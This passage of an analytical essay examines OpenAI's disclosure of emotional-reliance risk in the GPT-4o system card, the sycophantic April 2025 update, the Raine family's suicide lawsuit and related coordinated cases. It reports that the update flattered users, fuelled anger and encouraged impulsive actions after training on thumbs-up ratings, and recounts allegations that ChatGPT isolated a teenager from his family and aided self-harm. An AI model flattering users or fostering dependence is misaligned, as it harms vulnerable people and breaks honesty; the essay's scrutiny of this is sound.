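The section ends with a promise of further study and names no safeguard. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI paired risks with specific measures. For example, it ran a moderation program that blocked violent or erotic speech, and it told the voice version not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music. On the web page for the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI says it builds in "appropriate safeguards" before release, but a reader worried about emotional reliance could not have learned what they were.

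OpenAI also had no rule that could have stopped the release over emotional reliance, which was not among the four risk categories in its safety policy. The policy barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored too high in cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, or the ability to act autonomously.

A few remarks by testers are weak evidence, and more research was a reasonable response to them. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Laestadius and colleagues had already found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 online posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. GPT-4o had also been in ChatGPT for three months, so OpenAI was proposing to study the risk while the public was already exposed to it.

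### Research that did not reach the release decision

OpenAI did the research it had promised. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), produced with the MIT Media Lab, combined an automated analysis of more than three million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users reported more dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The correlation doesn't show whether heavy use or dependence came first, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

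A few weeks later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. It explained the mistake in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually candid account. During training, a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. In simplified form, the reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r scores one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy or safety, and each w sets how much that quality counts. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

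The new version did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It let the good results outweigh the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

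OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In the account, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for deciding on releases, which matters more for the disclosed risk than the update itself. This was almost nine months after the system card. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch.

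Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. To remedy the sycophancy, OpenAI restored the previous version, which was probably the one he had been using.

### The Raine family's allegations

According to his parents, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, a month after OpenAI published the card. They allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

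The complaint brings claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It also alleges that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, which supports that part of the allegation.

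On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content and how easily users could reach emergency services. In the post, four months after Adam's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This disclosure is far more useful than anything in the card's section on reliance because it identifies when the danger rises.

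### More safeguards, and an estimate of the scale

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts when its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering.

The following month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated what percentage of users showed signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages convert to the following numbers of people.

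| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap. Small errors also matter when a sign is this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 ordinary users, it would add 400,000 people to a row. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

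OpenAI also reported the effect of retraining. Clinicians compared an updated GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. Nobody has measured how many people these improvements helped, but they suggest that much of the problem lay in behaviour that a developer could change. OpenAI also said that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, more than 14 months after it disclosed the risk.

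### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. To the extent that anything about ChatGPT had contributed, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It said he had broken several of its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safeguards.

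OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people around him hadn't responded when he reached out to them. OpenAI accused the family of quoting his conversations selectively and filed fuller records under seal, so outsiders can't yet judge either side's account of the conversations.

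The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to be used.

### Can terms of use defeat an injury claim?

OpenAI can cite the terms in its defence as a waiver, because they state that people use ChatGPT at their own risk. The terms also set rules, which allows OpenAI to argue that Adam was at fault for breaking them.

The waiver is probably the weaker defence. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for physical injury. California also lets minors cancel most contracts. OpenAI's position would improve somewhat if the court decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product, because California courts enforce some waivers of ordinary negligence, such as those used by gyms, but not waivers of gross negligence.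 The Raines are also suing over their own loss of a son. They had not agreed to a waiver themselves, but a valid waiver by the person who died can sometimes block relatives' claims too.

The argument from misuse is stronger. If Adam deliberately evaded a safeguard, a jury could hold him partly responsible and reduce the damages accordingly, though it would have to judge him by the standard expected of a 16-year-old. But misuse is a complete defence only when a company could not reasonably have foreseen it. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI states that before each release it tested how its models answered questions about suicide, which shows that it expected users to ask them.

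A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is also a poor way to prevent self-harm, because the people most likely to break the rule are those in greatest danger. Tesla's instruction to stay attentive was similarly least effective for inattentive drivers. The parental consent requirement might have done more good if OpenAI had checked for consent, because an unchecked rule mostly gives the company something to cite later.

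### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025, seven other people or families who had sued OpenAI asked a California court to bring their suits and the Raines' before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February for what were by then 12 cases, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He put all 12 on hold until a judge had been assigned to run the combined proceeding, called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431).

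All eight suits in the original request make two kinds of claim. The design claim is that OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable testing and gave it features that foster dependency. The warning claim is that OpenAI failed to tell users, and the parents of minors, about dangers it knew of. Five of the suits concern deaths, including those of two teenagers under 18. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the request "a partisan presentation", and the request does contain slips, such as giving one man's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

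One of the later suits concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old who was not using ChatGPT. Her son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that the chatbot intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. No notice to the son could count as her consent, just as Tesla's manual could not bind the couple standing beside the road in Key Largo. A federal judge has allowed a related suit to proceed alongside the state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

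The number of lawsuits is growing quickly, though the cases are moving slowly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco judge in July 2026 that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes that week's filings, which also included the suits by eight states.

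Lawyers at Arnold & Porter point out on Mondaq that coordination does not address the merits of the claims. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026. No judge or jury appears to have decided whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of the deaths.

### How closely the disclosure matched the alleged harm

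The system card anticipated much of the mechanism that the plaintiffs describe, but not the outcome.

| Subject | OpenAI's section on reliance, August 2024 | Plaintiffs' allegations, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like manner | A realistic voice may lead people to treat the model as human | OpenAI gave ChatGPT mannerisms that conveyed human-like empathy |
| Memory | Remembering details makes the product compelling and could create dependence | ChatGPT stored intimate details in a way that fostered dependence |
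| Other relationships | Users may need less human contact, for better or worse | Constant availability could replace human relationships |
| Agreeing with the user | The model is "deferential", in that it lets people interrupt | ChatGPT mirrored and affirmed users' emotions |
| Delusions and suicide | Not mentioned | ChatGPT contributed to both |

OpenAI was also thinking mainly about voice, while much of the evidence in the Raine case consists of typed messages. And a person can rely on a chatbot for comfort without being harmed.

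The system card is some evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen harm of this general kind, though a lawyer for the company would quote the word "benign". But the section on this risk mentioned neither delusions nor suicide, so OpenAI can hardly argue that it warned users about them.

### Who could have acted on it

Few users would have seen this section of the card. The notice in ChatGPT itself was about mistakes, but a chatbot can make someone dependent without getting any facts wrong, so checking every answer would not have protected a user from this risk.

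If Adam's mother had read the card when he started using ChatGPT for homework, she would have learned that some testers had spoken to the model as if to a friend, and that OpenAI did not find this alarming but was looking into it. She might have asked him about it, but she would not have learned from the card which signs to look for, how much use was too much, or what to do if she was worried.

The system card was no use to a teenager in crisis. Reliance also develops gradually, and people who rely on a chatbot are the least inclined to distrust it. In the experiment on sycophancy labels, even an explicit banner did not reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood them.

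ChatGPT's suggestions to seek help were much better warnings than a published disclosure, because they reached Adam during the conversation and gave him something specific to do. If OpenAI's count of those suggestions is right, the company can fairly say that it did not rely on a document few users read.

The same count can also support the family's case. By the hundredth time, the conversations contained a great deal of evidence that telling him to seek help was not enough. If the family's figure of 377 flagged messages is right too, OpenAI had the means to notice. Tesla had the same problem with George McGee's earlier lockout from Autopilot. A developer that learns a warning isn't working for a particular person has a reason to try something else, such as involving a human.

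That is harder to design than to demand. A counsellor may also repeat the same advice many times, and the repetition may keep someone safe for a while and then fail. The sealed conversations matter here because the 100 suggestions mean a great deal unless the chatbot undermined them in between, in which case they mean little.

### Which safeguards were within reach?

OpenAI added most of the relevant safeguards within about a year of Adam's death. The last column gives a judgement on whether OpenAI could have added each one earlier.

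| Safeguard | When OpenAI introduced it | Could it have come earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for sycophancy before a release | After the April 2025 update | Probably, since OpenAI's own guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy |
| Parental controls | September 2025 | Almost certainly, since other online services had offered them for years |
| Retraining on distress and reliance | October 2025 | Partly, though it took clinicians' help to decide what a good answer was |
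| Standard tests for emotional reliance | Announced in October 2025 | Probably in a basic form, since the research was under way by early 2025 |
| Estimating which users are minors | January 2026 | Uncertain, since mistakes would restrict adults or miss teenagers |

OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised that the update was sycophantic. It changed the model's instructions within about three days of starting the release, and then withdrew the update. But restoring an old version is much easier than making a safer new one, so this speed is a poor guide to how long the other measures had to take.

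The delay in introducing parental controls is the hardest to excuse, because they required no advance in AI. But they might not have saved Adam, because his parents would have had to know that the controls existed, persuade him to link his account to theirs and recognise that he was no longer using ChatGPT only for homework. An automatic alert might have saved him, but only if his parents had set up the controls.

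The comparison with copyright is the weakest part of the family's case on design. A person who can't get a song lyric loses almost nothing, but a suicidal person whose chatbot suddenly refuses to talk may feel rejected or turn to a website with worse information. A better-designed chatbot would refuse to help with self-harm but keep talking and bring in other people. OpenAI's models were already supposed to refuse such help in 2024, so the difficult engineering problem was making them keep refusing throughout a long conversation.

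### OpenAI's case on causation

Suicide rarely has one cause, and OpenAI says that Adam was in serious difficulty before he ever opened ChatGPT. People in distress may seek out a chatbot because they are in distress. The World Health Organization's figures put the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its users resembled the world's population, the number of them who died by suicide each year would be about

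800 million × 9/100,000 = 72,000

A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT has raised the suicide rate. ChatGPT may also have talked some people out of suicide, and those cases wouldn't appear in lawsuits. A change of 1% in either direction would mean about 720 deaths a year, but would be too small to detect in national statistics.

A court has to answer a narrower question about one person. In California, the plaintiffs generally have to show that the product was a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. They also have unusually good evidence, because a chatbot's logs preserve every message on both sides, whereas nobody recorded what George McGee was thinking when he reached for his phone. A court can tell from the logs whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged a plan, but not what the person who died would have done without it.

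The argument about prior vulnerability doesn't wholly favour OpenAI. If hundreds of thousands of people in crisis use a product every week, its maker has to design for them too. OpenAI acknowledged this in its account of the withdrawn update, saying that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that it had a responsibility to adjust. It added that it had seen much less of this a year earlier, which is a reasonable defence for 2024 but weakens with each month after that.

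### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents the reaction. Some users described the change as losing a friend. One had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui did not exist without GPT-4o.

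These users provide OpenAI's best argument from autonomy. Most were not claiming injury in court. Many found GPT-4o a steady and non-judgemental source of support, and objected when the company took it away for reasons unrelated to them. Any safeguard strict enough to prevent attachment would have taken away something they valued, and some may have had nobody else to talk to.

But their grief is also what OpenAI said in 2024 that it would look into. By the time they were grieving, an attachment that had looked harmless in a tester's remark had become strong enough to make a product hard to withdraw. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that the danger grows when users rely on an AI intensively or exclusively and lack human support. Those conditions can be hard to recognise from inside the relationship.

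Respect for adults' choices is a reason to keep such a chatbot available to them. It is a much weaker reason to offer it to a 16-year-old on the same terms, or to let it help an adult with a suicide plan. At least in principle, OpenAI could have changed how GPT-4o responded to users in crisis without making it colder in ordinary conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

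### What a single case can prove

Whatever the outcome of the litigation in San Francisco, OpenAI's own account establishes that a developer can disclose a risk, study it and go on releasing new versions without testing for it.

It is much harder to show that the disclosure replaced a safeguard. OpenAI might have done even less about emotional reliance if nobody there had written about it. The company blamed the April 2025 mistake on gaps in its tests and on users' favourable ratings, and never suggested that its staff thought the system card had dealt with the problem.

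People also study these six paragraphs because lawsuits followed. OpenAI disclosed other weaknesses in the same card, such as a tendency to speak foreign languages with the wrong accent, and hardly anyone has since asked whether the company fixed them. A fairer test would be to list every risk named in a large set of old system cards, record which ones received safeguards and how soon, and compare the harm that followed, but nobody seems to have done this.

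The coordinated cases may at least reveal what happened inside OpenAI. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to combine the suits expect to question at least 20 company employees and collect terabytes of records. The testimony and records could show what the researchers who studied emotional reliance told the people who approved each release, and whether the company rejected any proposed safeguards.
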